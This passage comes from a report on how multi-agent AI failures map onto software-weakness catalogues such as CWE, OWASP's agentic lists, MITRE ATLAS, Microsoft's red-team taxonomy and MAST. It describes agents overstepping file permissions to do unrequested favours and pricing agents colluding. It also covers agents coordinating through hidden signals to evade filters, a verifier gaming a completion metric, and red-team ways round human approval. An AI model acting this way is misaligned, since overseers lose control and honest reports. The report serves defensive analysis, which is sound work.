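if checker.approves(report):
    release(report.transfer)
```

The checker works as intended, but it receives only the worker's description of the invoice. The company can fix this by giving the checker the original invoice and the supplier's record, and using ordinary code to compare the account numbers. Using a different model for the checker may also help, though two models can miss the same errors.

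An entry for this mistake could read, "The product relies on one agent to approve another's work, but does not give the approving agent independent evidence." This entry would pass all three questions. A reviewer can find the mistake by listing what each approval depends on. A tester can compare how often the checker misses the worker's real errors with how often it misses errors planted at random. In the earlier example, those rates would be 60% and 10%, which would clearly suggest that the two agents aren't independent.

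Missing checks on shared channels could also have an entry. It would cover systems that let agents act on claims from shared notes or messages without recording where each claim came from or comparing it with a reliable source. Authentication alone doesn't solve this. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and verifying claims both significantly reduced collusion. Auditing would be less effective against signals hidden in ordinary text.

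*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) provides the best evidence for treating the system as the product. In its simulations, two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each could edit only the files it owned. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. When the experimenters made the reviewer unavailable, the file's owner often made the change for the other agent, even though nobody had told the agents to help each other and they had no shared reward.

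Across four models, this happened at least once in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another. Some tasks contained a trap, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's software although a safe alternative existed. On those tasks, 43.7% of the favours caused harm. The models differed greatly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of such cases. The agents had permission to make every edit they made.

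Choudhury and colleagues tried several rules with one model, GPT-6-Luna, which normally did favours on 86% of tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced the rate to 61%, because owners still saw the requests in the shared channel and acted on them. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required reduced the rate to zero, but agents that needed someone else's file then had to wait for the reviewer, and the rule also prevented harmless favours.

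That rule is least privilege applied to each task, so CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges) comes close to describing the mistake. The company could enforce the rule in the platform by letting an agent write only to the files its current task requires. The agents then couldn't bypass the reviewer this way, even if they still tried to help each other. Examining the permissions of the whole system reveals a fairly ordinary design fault, even though no single part appears faulty.

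The reply doesn't work for the two ink sellers, because their agents belong to different companies and no product includes both. Garra tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt was the least effective, charging sellers for the expected damages from high prices worked better, and adding another competitor worked best. Regulators or marketplaces could adopt the last two, but a developer can't ship them as a patch for one seller's agent.

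If a single vendor set prices for both companies and pooled their private data, someone could examine that one product and describe the data sharing as a design mistake. But MITRE's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and overcharging buyers for ink harms none of these.

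## How are taxonomies of AI failures being built?

Because CWE has no entry for many of the failures between agents, several groups have begun building their own taxonomies of AI failures. Each group had to decide whether to classify attacks, causes, failures or harms. Causes are the easiest to turn into weakness entries, since an entry has to give developers something to change. Each group also needed examples, and where those come from largely determines which failures a taxonomy leaves out.

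### Expert opinion and incident records

OWASP built its agentic list mainly from expert opinion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that hundreds of people contributed and that OWASP received thousands of comments. A board of specialists from organisations such as NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute also reviewed the work. This process can establish that many informed people consider a risk important, but not that two of them would file the same incident under the same item. They often might not, because the items are of different kinds. Agent goal hijack (ASI01) is an attack, insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) is a condition of the product, and cascading failures (ASI08) are a way damage spreads.

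In its press release, OWASP (2025) described the list's guidance as grounded in real-world attacks, but when Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the list, they named an incident for only six of the ten items. They gave none for identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, or human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). Cascading failures and trust exploitation are also two of the three items with no counterpart in CWE, so anyone writing CWE entries for them would have few public cases to start from.

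For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP compared expert opinion with incident data for the first time. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to sort the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. The project's leaders kept the incidents' share low because they feared that one noisy year of data could override the practitioners' judgement.

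Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it wouldn't have reached the top ten on incident counts alone. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, good defences keep the incident count low, and the risk would grow if teams stopped spending money on them.

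The weighting alone doesn't explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's position in the vote and in the incident record, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best 11th in the record, so its average position would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the list, reports that the vote and the record fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. If that risk was second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have ranked first. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of positions, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the record.

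OWASP's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because people would also have taken a high count as a sign of high risk. The low count may partly reflect how OWASP sorted the incidents. Prompt injection usually causes harm indirectly, such as by running a command or leaking a record, so a classifier that picks one category per incident could easily pick the consequence rather than the injection. Shifat and colleagues allowed several risks per advisory, and prompt injection was the third most common risk in their sample.

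Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP argues that voters underrate the risk, given that a wrong answer can now lead an agent to take a wrong action. The gap probably also depends on the choice of databases. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their sample of advisories, so most of OWASP's cases presumably came from the database of AI harms. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked low in the incident record too.

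The vote and the record agree much better on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agree most clearly on this risk.

### Observed attacks

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS sorts what attackers do into tactics (their aims at each stage of an attack) and techniques (how they achieve those aims). MITRE takes the techniques from attacks on real systems and researchers' demonstrations, and publishes case studies that follow an attack from start to finish.

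With ATLAS, an analyst could break an attack on the worker's memory into steps, from the supplier's email in March to the payment in May. A defender could then decide at which step to block the attack.

Mapping a technique to a weakness is harder because one technique can exploit several different mistakes. Indirect prompt injection worked against the editor framework Theia because Theia loaded templates from untrusted folders, and against the trading agent Vibe-Trading partly because the agent had a general shell tool. An ATLAS entry for the technique is useful for testing both products, but they need different fixes.

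ATLAS also doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker. If the planner in the invoice system outputs a made-up fact and the checker accepts it, there is no attack technique to list. ATLAS leaves out new attacks until someone carries them out or demonstrates them.

### Red-team experience

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws before outsiders do, published a taxonomy of failures in agents in April 2025. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe the work as a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. The team tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code and threat models, consulted other groups at Microsoft and interviewed outside developers.

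One taxonomy of failures in AI systems with agents lists 27 failure modes and classifies each as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure damages the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. A novel failure occurs only in systems with agents, while an existing one also occurs in other AI systems but matters more when agents are involved.

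| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, including loss of an organisation's knowledge | 6, including agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7, including hallucinations | 10, including memory poisoning |

The safety column includes failures that CWE's definitions largely rule out. In one of the taxonomy's scenarios, an agent manages calendars for colleagues around the world and, without being told whom to favour, gives the convenient hours to those in the United States. Some employees have to attend meetings at night, although no data leaks and nothing breaks.

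Bryan and colleagues list effects, such as incorrect decision-making and denial of service, separately from failure modes, which makes causes easier to find in their taxonomy than in OWASP's lists. But the failure modes still mix conditions of the product, such as "incorrect permissions", with attacker actions, such as "agent injection". In an agent injection, for example, an attacker might add ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instruct them all to vote the same way. This works because the system has a familiar weakness, missing authorization (CWE-862), which lets the attacker add voters.

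The first version was largely a set of predictions. In June 2026, the red team revised it after a year of testing deployed agents, which confirmed some predictions and disproved others. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes seven additions:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a third-party component changes an agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions, without any malicious code.
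- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check.
- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** a screen contains instructions that a person wouldn't notice, such as text too small to read.
- **Session context contamination:** data planted early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
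- **Abuse of MCP and plugins:** one malicious server, for example, overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.
- **Disclosure of capabilities or architecture:** the agent reveals its tools or the rules that trigger human approval.

The red team most consistently exploited ways around human approval. It sometimes sent so many requests that people stopped reading them, or divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. The team often learned what it needed for an attack just by asking the agent how it worked.

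Some of the additions would convert easily into weaknesses. Inter-agent trust escalation works because the coordinating agent grants permissions based on a role that another agent claims for itself, which is reliance on untrusted input in a security decision (CWE-807). To prevent this, Microsoft recommends verifying each agent's identity cryptographically. Session context contamination is much harder to convert because no single message has to break a rule.

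All seven additions involve an attacker or give an attacker useful information. A red team's job is to attack, so its year of work was unlikely to reveal failures that develop slowly without an adversary, such as employees forgetting how to do work they have handed to agents. In its summary of the findings, Microsoft gives frequencies only in words, such as "very high", and doesn't report whether two testers would give the same failure the same name.

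Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's agentic list are not independent. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's project, is on OWASP's review board, as is Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft refers to an earlier OWASP list of agentic threats. The inclusion of memory poisoning by both Microsoft and OWASP is therefore weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be.

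### Execution traces

Cemri and colleagues built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by studying 150 execution traces, which are logs of everything agents write and do during a task. The taxonomy, released in 2025, sorts problems into 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. For example, an agent may repeat a step, ignore another agent's input, or stop before finishing the task. Cemri and colleagues later used an LLM to label more than 1,600 traces.

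To check the definitions, three people labelled 15 traces independently. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, using this formula:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two people would agree on half the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. This is a much better test of a taxonomy than a vote, because it measures whether people can apply the categories consistently. But 15 traces is a small sample, and people who have worked on a set of definitions are likely to agree on them more than outsiders would.

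*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper from outside the MAST team, reports somewhat lower agreement. The study reduced MAST to four common categories and trained annotators with backgrounds in software engineering. Three of them independently chose a main category for each failed run, and their Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators, was 0.62. This isn't directly comparable with 0.88, since choosing one main category is a different task from marking every failure mode in a trace. The annotators agreed more about where a repair should start, with all three picking the same step in about 74% of cases and at least two doing so in about 96%.

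LLM judges are cheaper than people but have trouble with finer distinctions. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judges given the same final answer, along with the correct one, disagreed about the specific cause of failure. They might have done better with the whole trace, since the final answer often doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

Researchers also don't always use MAST's labels the same way. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses mode 2.4 to mean information withholding, in which an agent fails to share something relevant. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to mean that agents interpret the same target differently. Adding the two papers' counts for this mode would therefore combine different failures. CWE reduces this problem by giving each entry a fixed definition and usage notes, although the mislabelled CVE records show that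 these don't prevent every error.

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that doesn't achieve the task's objective, but a failure mode can also occur in a run that does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares how often three models' runs contained incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
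| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs more clearly than any other failure mode. This is partly true by definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has verified it incorrectly. Still, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained this mistake, perhaps because another agent corrected the result or the error didn't matter. Like a software weakness, a MAST failure mode can be present without causing harm.

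MAST's definition of failure excludes some important cases. If two agents selling ink keep prices high and their owners make more money, both agents have achieved their objective, so this doesn't count as a failure under MAST. The same applies to an assistant that summarises a user's email correctly while secretly forwarding it to an attacker, if the objective was only to write the summary.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 runs has only about a 14% chance of appearing in 150 traces.

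The failure modes in a taxonomy depend on which systems were studied as much as on the number of traces. Cemri and colleagues built MAST from traces of agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would. Some of its failure modes have no equivalent in MAST, such as "undiscovered capability", where an agent has a capability that the other agents never find. Three MAST modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own context: repeating a step, losing the conversation's history and restarting the conversation.

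### Theory

A theory of how agents interact can predict failures before anyone observes them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others.

In the invoice system, the planner and the worker miscoordinate if they share the goal of paying the right account but the planner reads the shared notes before the worker updates them. Two companies' agents are in conflict if each keeps raising its bid for the same delivery slot until the winner pays more than the slot is worth. The ink sellers are an example of collusion.

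Sorting a failure into one of these groups requires knowing the agents' goals. This is easy for the ink sellers, whose prompts ask for long-run profit, but harder when a checker approves a mistake, because it may be unclear from the log whether the checker was trying to find errors or to get the task finished. Two people could therefore classify the same failure differently even if they agree on what happened.

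Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors. The examples here apply them to the invoice system and similar products.

| Risk factor | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | The checker sees only the worker's report, not the invoice |
| Network effects | One false account number in the shared notes reaches every agent that reads them |
| Selection pressures | Companies keep whichever pricing agent earns most, and so favour agents that keep prices high |
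| Destabilising dynamics | Two agents respond to each other's price cuts faster than anyone can intervene |
| Commitment and trust | A buyer's agent rejects a good deal because it can't be sure the seller's agent will keep to it |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents pursues an aim that no single member has |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a harmful request so that no agent sees all of it |

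Some of these risk factors are more useful than the failure groups for writing weakness entries. A developer can't directly remove "miscoordination", but can remove an information asymmetry by giving the checker the original invoice. Developers can't remove selection pressures this way, because those come from the market or from training and aren't part of any one product.

The theory covers failures that vulnerability databases would never record, including high ink prices. It leaves out mistakes a single agent can make alone, and it doesn't by itself show how often these failures happen. Hammond and colleagues add case studies, including one on false claims and bias spreading through networks of AI systems and another on unprompted attacks against overseer agents.

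### Gap analysis

Some researchers start from an existing taxonomy and look for what it omits. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose adding 17 threat classes to OWASP's guide for people who assess multi-agent systems. They judged that the guide didn't cover 10 of these classes and only partly covered the other 7.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call their approach anticipatory, meaning they try to identify threats before any incident occurs, so they can include failures that no database has recorded. One class of failure comes from a defence. Researchers on collusion have suggested that a monitor could paraphrase messages between agents to destroy hidden signals, but the paraphrase could also drop a detail that the next agent needs.

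"Emergent collusion", one of the seven partly covered classes, means agents reinforce each other's outputs for mutual gain. For example, a verifier might always accept another agent's work to keep the task completion rate high. The proposed mechanism is that agents approve each other's work without any outside check. According to Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, OWASP's guide covers a loss of trust between agents but not agents cooperating to satisfy a metric.

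In "emergent covert coordination", which they say the guide doesn't cover at all, agents develop private codes or change their behaviour to coordinate secretly or get past safety filters. For example, a planner and a verifier might gradually settle on a harmless-looking marker that lets them bypass a filter on explicit wording.

Both classes have a definition, a mechanism and a hypothetical scenario, but no supporting experiment or incident. The closest study that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt cite used a hidden-role game to measure how consistently a group of "traitors" voted together. The game assigned the traitor roles, so the study doesn't show that collusion emerges without instructions. Other researchers have found better evidence, mostly in simulations, of agents sending hidden signals and setting high prices, but not of a verifier approving everything to protect a success rate.

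OWASP has since included collusion in its agentic list, under rogue agents (ASI10). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises these as compromised or malicious agents that may collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. This description still doesn't fit the verifier in the example, which is not compromised and may have no harmful aim beyond a high score.

A gap analysis also depends on the taxonomy it starts from. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt show what one guide lacks, but other lists may well cover the threats it omits. In one of their classes, "unsafe delegation escalation", a verifier inherits an executor's permissions and starts carrying out tasks. The guide may not mention this, but CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges) describes the mistake well.

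Several of the classes overlap. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say that a hallucinated inference could trigger both reasoning collapse and goal drift, which are separate classes in the same table. One incident could therefore count three times. They didn't test whether other people could tell the classes apart, so a test like the one for MAST would be a sensible next step.

### One incident under four taxonomies

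Suppose the planner in the invoice system tells the checker, "The supplier confirmed its new account number by phone." The planner's LLM made up the call, no attacker was involved, and the account number is wrong. The checker, which can't see phone records, accepts the claim and releases the payment.

| Taxonomy | Best label | What the label describes | Could it become a weakness entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
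| OWASP's agentic list | Cascading failures (ASI08) | The spread of the error | No, because spread is a consequence |
| Microsoft | Hallucinations | The planner's false claim | Hardly, because almost any LLM can make something up |
| MAST | Incorrect verification | The checker's mistaken approval | Yes, if the entry states why the check failed |
| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Hallucinated inference | The false claim and the trust placed in it | Partly, because a developer can change what the checker trusts |

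All four taxonomies can describe the incident without an attacker, and none treats the payment tool as the problem. They differ mainly in which part of the incident they name, so an analyst who searched for reports of "hallucinations" would find the incident if it were classified under Microsoft's taxonomy but not under MAST.

OWASP's label, cascading failure, is the loosest fit. SC Media reports that OWASP defines it as an initial defect that grows into system-wide damage, and one wrong payment falls well short of that. But *OWASP ASI08*, a glossary entry from the security company PointGuard AI, includes a pattern in which a planner hallucinates unsafe steps and another agent carries them out automatically. This incident is similar, except that the invoice system had a checker in between. OWASP's LLM list also has a misinformation label (LLM07), which now covers false output that influences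 an agent's action. An analyst could therefore classify the incident as misinformation when focusing on the false claim, or as a cascading failure when focusing on its spread.

Under Microsoft's taxonomy, the planner's made-up story about the phone call is a hallucination, and the payment falls under the effect "incorrect decision-making". Inter-agent trust escalation doesn't apply, because the planner wasn't compromised and didn't claim a false identity or extra permissions. Loss of data provenance is closer, but it covers data that loses the record of its origin as it passes between agents, and the made-up story had no origin to record.

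MAST's label identifies the step where the system could have stopped the payment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar case, in which agents worked one after another to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence, and the group settled on a confident estimate. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking under MAST.

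In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example of a hallucinated inference, which is almost the same as the incident, one agent invents a function and the verifier accepts it because of prior trust. However, their taxonomy would label the incident differently if the agents had different motives. If the planner made the claim to avoid a rejection, knowing that nobody had called, the label would be trust misuse between legitimate agents. If the checker doubted the claim but approved it to keep the completion rate high, the label would be emergent collusion. The log could contain the same messages in all three cases, so people who had only the log could not reliably choose between the labels.

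The developer's fix is still much the same in every case. The program should require the planner to give a call record number, and ordinary code should look up that record and compare the account numbers before the request reaches the checker. The planner can still invent a call and the checker can still approve requests too readily, but the program no longer releases money for a call that has no record.

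A weakness entry based on MAST's label should describe the missing evidence, not the agents' motives. Independent evidence is also missing when the checker sees only the worker's report, so one entry on approval without such evidence could cover both cases. To test for this weakness, someone could plant 100 false claims and count how many the system acts on.

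## How has coverage of multi-agent threats been measured?

A few researchers have tried to measure how much security taxonomies leave out. The most ambitious attempt, a study from March 2026, scored 16 security frameworks on 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A framework here is any document that helps organisations find or reduce risks, such as a catalogue of attacks or a government checklist.

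The 16 did not include CWE, and the only MITRE catalogue among them was ATLAS. The scores therefore don't directly measure how well weakness lists cover multi-agent threats. Someone could apply the same method to CWE, but the method's problems would still apply.

### 193 threats and 3,088 scores

The researchers first compiled technical descriptions of multi-agent systems. They then had generative AI propose about 1,700 threats to these systems and reduced them to 193 items in nine categories. Domain experts validated the result. Each item groups more specific threats. For example, "Episodic memory", an item in the data leakage category, covers six ways an agent's record of past events could leak secrets.

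Each framework then got a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. These are the three categories with the lowest average scores and the two with the highest:

| Category | Items | Mean score | Mean, rescaled so that 1 is 0% and 3 is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | 34 | 1.231 | 12% |
| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 | 17% |
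| Trust exploitation (abuse of the trust between agents) | 34 | 1.369 | 18% |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 1.543 | 27% |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | 1.578 | 29% |

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a suite of five documents that includes the agentic top ten, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model with matching defences, tied for second at 62.2% with a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines had the lowest coverage, at 6.2%.

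Five items scored 1 in every framework. Three concern the planning methods Monte Carlo tree search, which searches through possible sequences of actions, and hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into steps. The fourth is the exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits. The fifth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category, and it's unclear what a framework would have to include to cover it.

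### What 65.3% means

A framework's coverage percentage is the share of the 193 items on which it scored at least 2 on a scale of 1 to 3. OWASP scored 3 on 28 items, 2 on 98 and 1 on 67, so its coverage is 126/193, or 65.3%. Its mean score is 1.798, which is 40% of the way from 1 to 3. Dividing the mean by three would be a mistake, because a framework that covers nothing scores 1 on every item and would get 33.3%.

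Both figures are correct. Coverage is 65.3% if indirect guidance counts as full coverage and 40% if it counts as half. If only direct and specific mitigations count, coverage is 14.5%.

| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Rescaled mean | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 40% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 33% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 33% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 31% | 9.8% |
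| GAO AI Accountability Framework | 40.9% | 20% | 0% |

The last row suggests that a score of 2 was too easy to get. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its framework in 2021, before companies were building agents on LLMs. The researchers write that the framework has no specific technical controls, yet they gave it a 2 on 79 items. That puts it close to the 44.0% for Google's guide to securing AI agents. Apparently, a general duty to monitor a system counts as moderate coverage of many specific threats. CWE might also score well under such a rule, since a broad Class can be loosely relevant to almost any threat.

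The same category mean can also reflect very different levels of coverage. A mean of 1.578 could come from 58% of the scores being 2 and the rest 1, or from 29% being 3 and the rest 1. A mean above 2 guarantees that most scores are above 1, and a mean below 1.5 guarantees that most are not, but a mean between those values guarantees neither. The paper's threshold for meaningful coverage by most frameworks, 1.6, falls in that range. For non-determinism, the share of scores above 1 must be between 12% and 23%, so coverage of that category is low regardless of the threshold.

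The study's abstract, by contrast, understates coverage when it states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. OWASP's mean score for identity and provenance is 2.16 over 19 items. Even if every covered item scored 3, at least 11 of the 19, a majority, must have scored above 1.

### How reliable are the scores?

The analysis of the frameworks includes no figure for agreement between raters, which matters because many of the scores must have been close calls. For example, if a framework has good advice on one of the six memory threats and nothing on the other five, a careful rater could defend a 1, a 2 or perhaps a 3.

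Changing very few scores would change some of the rankings. The study ranks the CDAO toolkit above OWASP on threats that arise while a system is operating, with mean scores of 1.651 and 1.642. Over 109 items, that is a difference of one point, so changing a single score could produce a tie. OWASP's overall lead over the CDAO toolkit is more robust, at 25 points.

The write-up also contains small errors. It credits OWASP with the best score in five categories but lists only four, including one tie. It says the CDAO toolkit has the broadest moderate coverage, at 57.5% of items, but later gives 59.1% for ATFAA-SHIELD. These errors don't change the main results.

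The list of threats is probably a bigger problem than the scoring. The researchers say their items are plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. A language model can produce plausible attacks indefinitely by listing ways each technology might leak data, behave unpredictably or abuse trust. Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks each have a separate item in all three categories, so a framework that ignores both methods loses marks six times.

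Expert reviewers can remove threats that make no sense, but they are much less likely to notice missing ones. They also tend to know some parts of a system better than others. If one certified professional reviews a list that ranges from graphics chips to approval screens, the result depends heavily on that person's specialism, and there is no second review to reveal this. Several of the detailed threats concern NVIDIA products such as Triton and Fleet Command, so the technical descriptions behind the list may have leaned towards one vendor.

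Overlapping items distort averages in either direction. Suppose a category has ten items and a framework covers one of them, or 10%. Splitting the covered item into five narrower ones would raise coverage to 5 of 14, or 36%, although neither the framework nor the threats have changed. Splitting the nine uncovered items instead would lower coverage.

The three lowest-scoring categories also have the most items, 34 each. They may score low partly because they are split into very specialised threats, which general guidance rarely covers. The non-determinism category includes several threats about temperature settings in different parts of a system, and one about servers running different versions of the same software. It also includes prompt injection through retrieved documents. Its score of 1.231 is therefore decent evidence that frameworks barely cover these 34 items, but weaker evidence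 that they neglect non-determinism itself.

### Benchmarks on a grid of attacks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers on LLM security. They merged different names for the same attack, including 29 names for one well-known attack, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 types, 106 of which they added because no paper in the collection mentioned them.

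The study then placed each attack type on a grid of four aims and six techniques and checked which cells public benchmarks test. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether planted content can hijack an agent. The numbers below are counts of attack types, and "tested" means that at least one of these benchmarks covers the cell.

| Attacker's aim | Changed instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or audio | Planted content | Model internals |
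|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | 78, tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack tools or actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells in a grid of four aims and six techniques, or 25%. Three more benchmarks added no new cells. But the six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so coverage is about 80% if each type counts equally. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of types in a cell partly reflects how much researchers have studied it. That is a fair objection, but the 25% depends on how finely the grid is divided. The same benchmarks would cover 75% of a grid divided only by aim (three of four) and 83% of one divided only by technique (five of six).

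Neither figure means that the benchmarks test most of the attacks in a cell. For example, HarmBench has 18 attack methods, but the four cells it reaches contain 364 attack types.

The empty row and column are more informative than any of the percentages. They show that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service or manipulate a model's internals, however the rest of the grid is divided. Yet Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks only the content of an answer would record that as a success for the model.

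Whether a threat has a benchmark is a poor guide to how well CWE covers it. Unlimited consumption has no benchmark, although CWE-770 is a close counterpart. Two of the benchmarks covered here are dedicated to prompt injection, which has only a partial counterpart in CWE.

The audit discloses more about its method than the study of 16 frameworks does. A benchmark covers a cell fully if it has a dedicated test suite or at least five methods there, and partly if it has one to four. Counting only full coverage lowers the number of covered cells from six to four. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and agreed on the exact type 70% of the time and on the cell 86% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for cells. These figures measure only how consistently people can sort attacks. The 25% also depends on how the researchers assigned benchmarks to cells, which they did by reading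 documentation, without a similar agreement test.

Iyer and colleagues also checked their collection against an independent survey. Only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers were in the collection, but the taxonomy included the techniques from the other 18. This is reassuring, though the grid shows that the taxonomy still has gaps. It has no type for stealing information through planted content, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells.

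For multi-agent systems, the audit's main limitation is that it includes only deliberate attacks. The extracting LLM was instructed to skip failures that no adversary had triggered, such as hallucinations. The grid therefore cannot include two pricing agents that keep ink expensive or a checker that approves an honest mistake.

### Two threat lists for one protocol

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) has a narrower subject, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and catalogues 48 threats to it. For comparison, the researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that generates threats using STRIDE, a long-established checklist with headings such as spoofing and denial of service. An LLM judge then looked for each of the 48 threats in the tool's output, and several generated threats could together count as a match. The output fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 (66.7%).

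Two annotators with experience of cybersecurity and multi-agent applications reviewed the 16 unmatched threats. One labelled all 16 as distinct and the other labelled 15 as distinct, so they agreed on 93.75%. However, Cohen's kappa is zero because chance agreement is also 93.75%. An annotator who labels every threat as distinct will agree with the other on 15 of 16, whether or not either has read the threats carefully. The labels may well be right, but testing whether annotators can recognise an overlap would require a mixture of matched and unmatched threats.

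### Measuring CWE's coverage

None of these studies scores CWE, and no published study seems to. A good one would start with the choice of threats. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, points out that claims about a benchmark's coverage can't be justified unless its makers explain why they chose certain attacks. The same is true of a list of threats for scoring CWE.

The people who sample the threats should have no part in writing CWE or the entries that might fill its gaps. They should also use several sources, because published vulnerability records rarely include failures without an attacker and, used alone, would make CWE's coverage look better than it is. Execution traces would add ordinary failures between agents, and experiments would add collusion. The researchers should decide how many threats to take from each source before anyone scores them, merge duplicates,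 and report the results by source, because a single total would mostly reflect the mix of sources.

With 200 randomly drawn threats and a true coverage of 50%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. With 50 threats from each of four sources, it would be about 14 points for each source. These margins are small enough to distinguish a list that covers most failures between agents from one that covers few, but too large to rank two lists whose coverage differs by 3 points.

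The matching rule can affect measured coverage more than the sample does. CWE covers 100% of the risks on OWASP's LLM list if any cross-reference counts as a match. Coverage falls to about 70% if at least one of the mistakes under each risk must have a close counterpart in CWE, and it is lower still if every mistake must have one. A strict rule would require a yes to all three questions about cause, entry and advice. Researchers should publish the rule before scoring, with worked examples of borderline cases.

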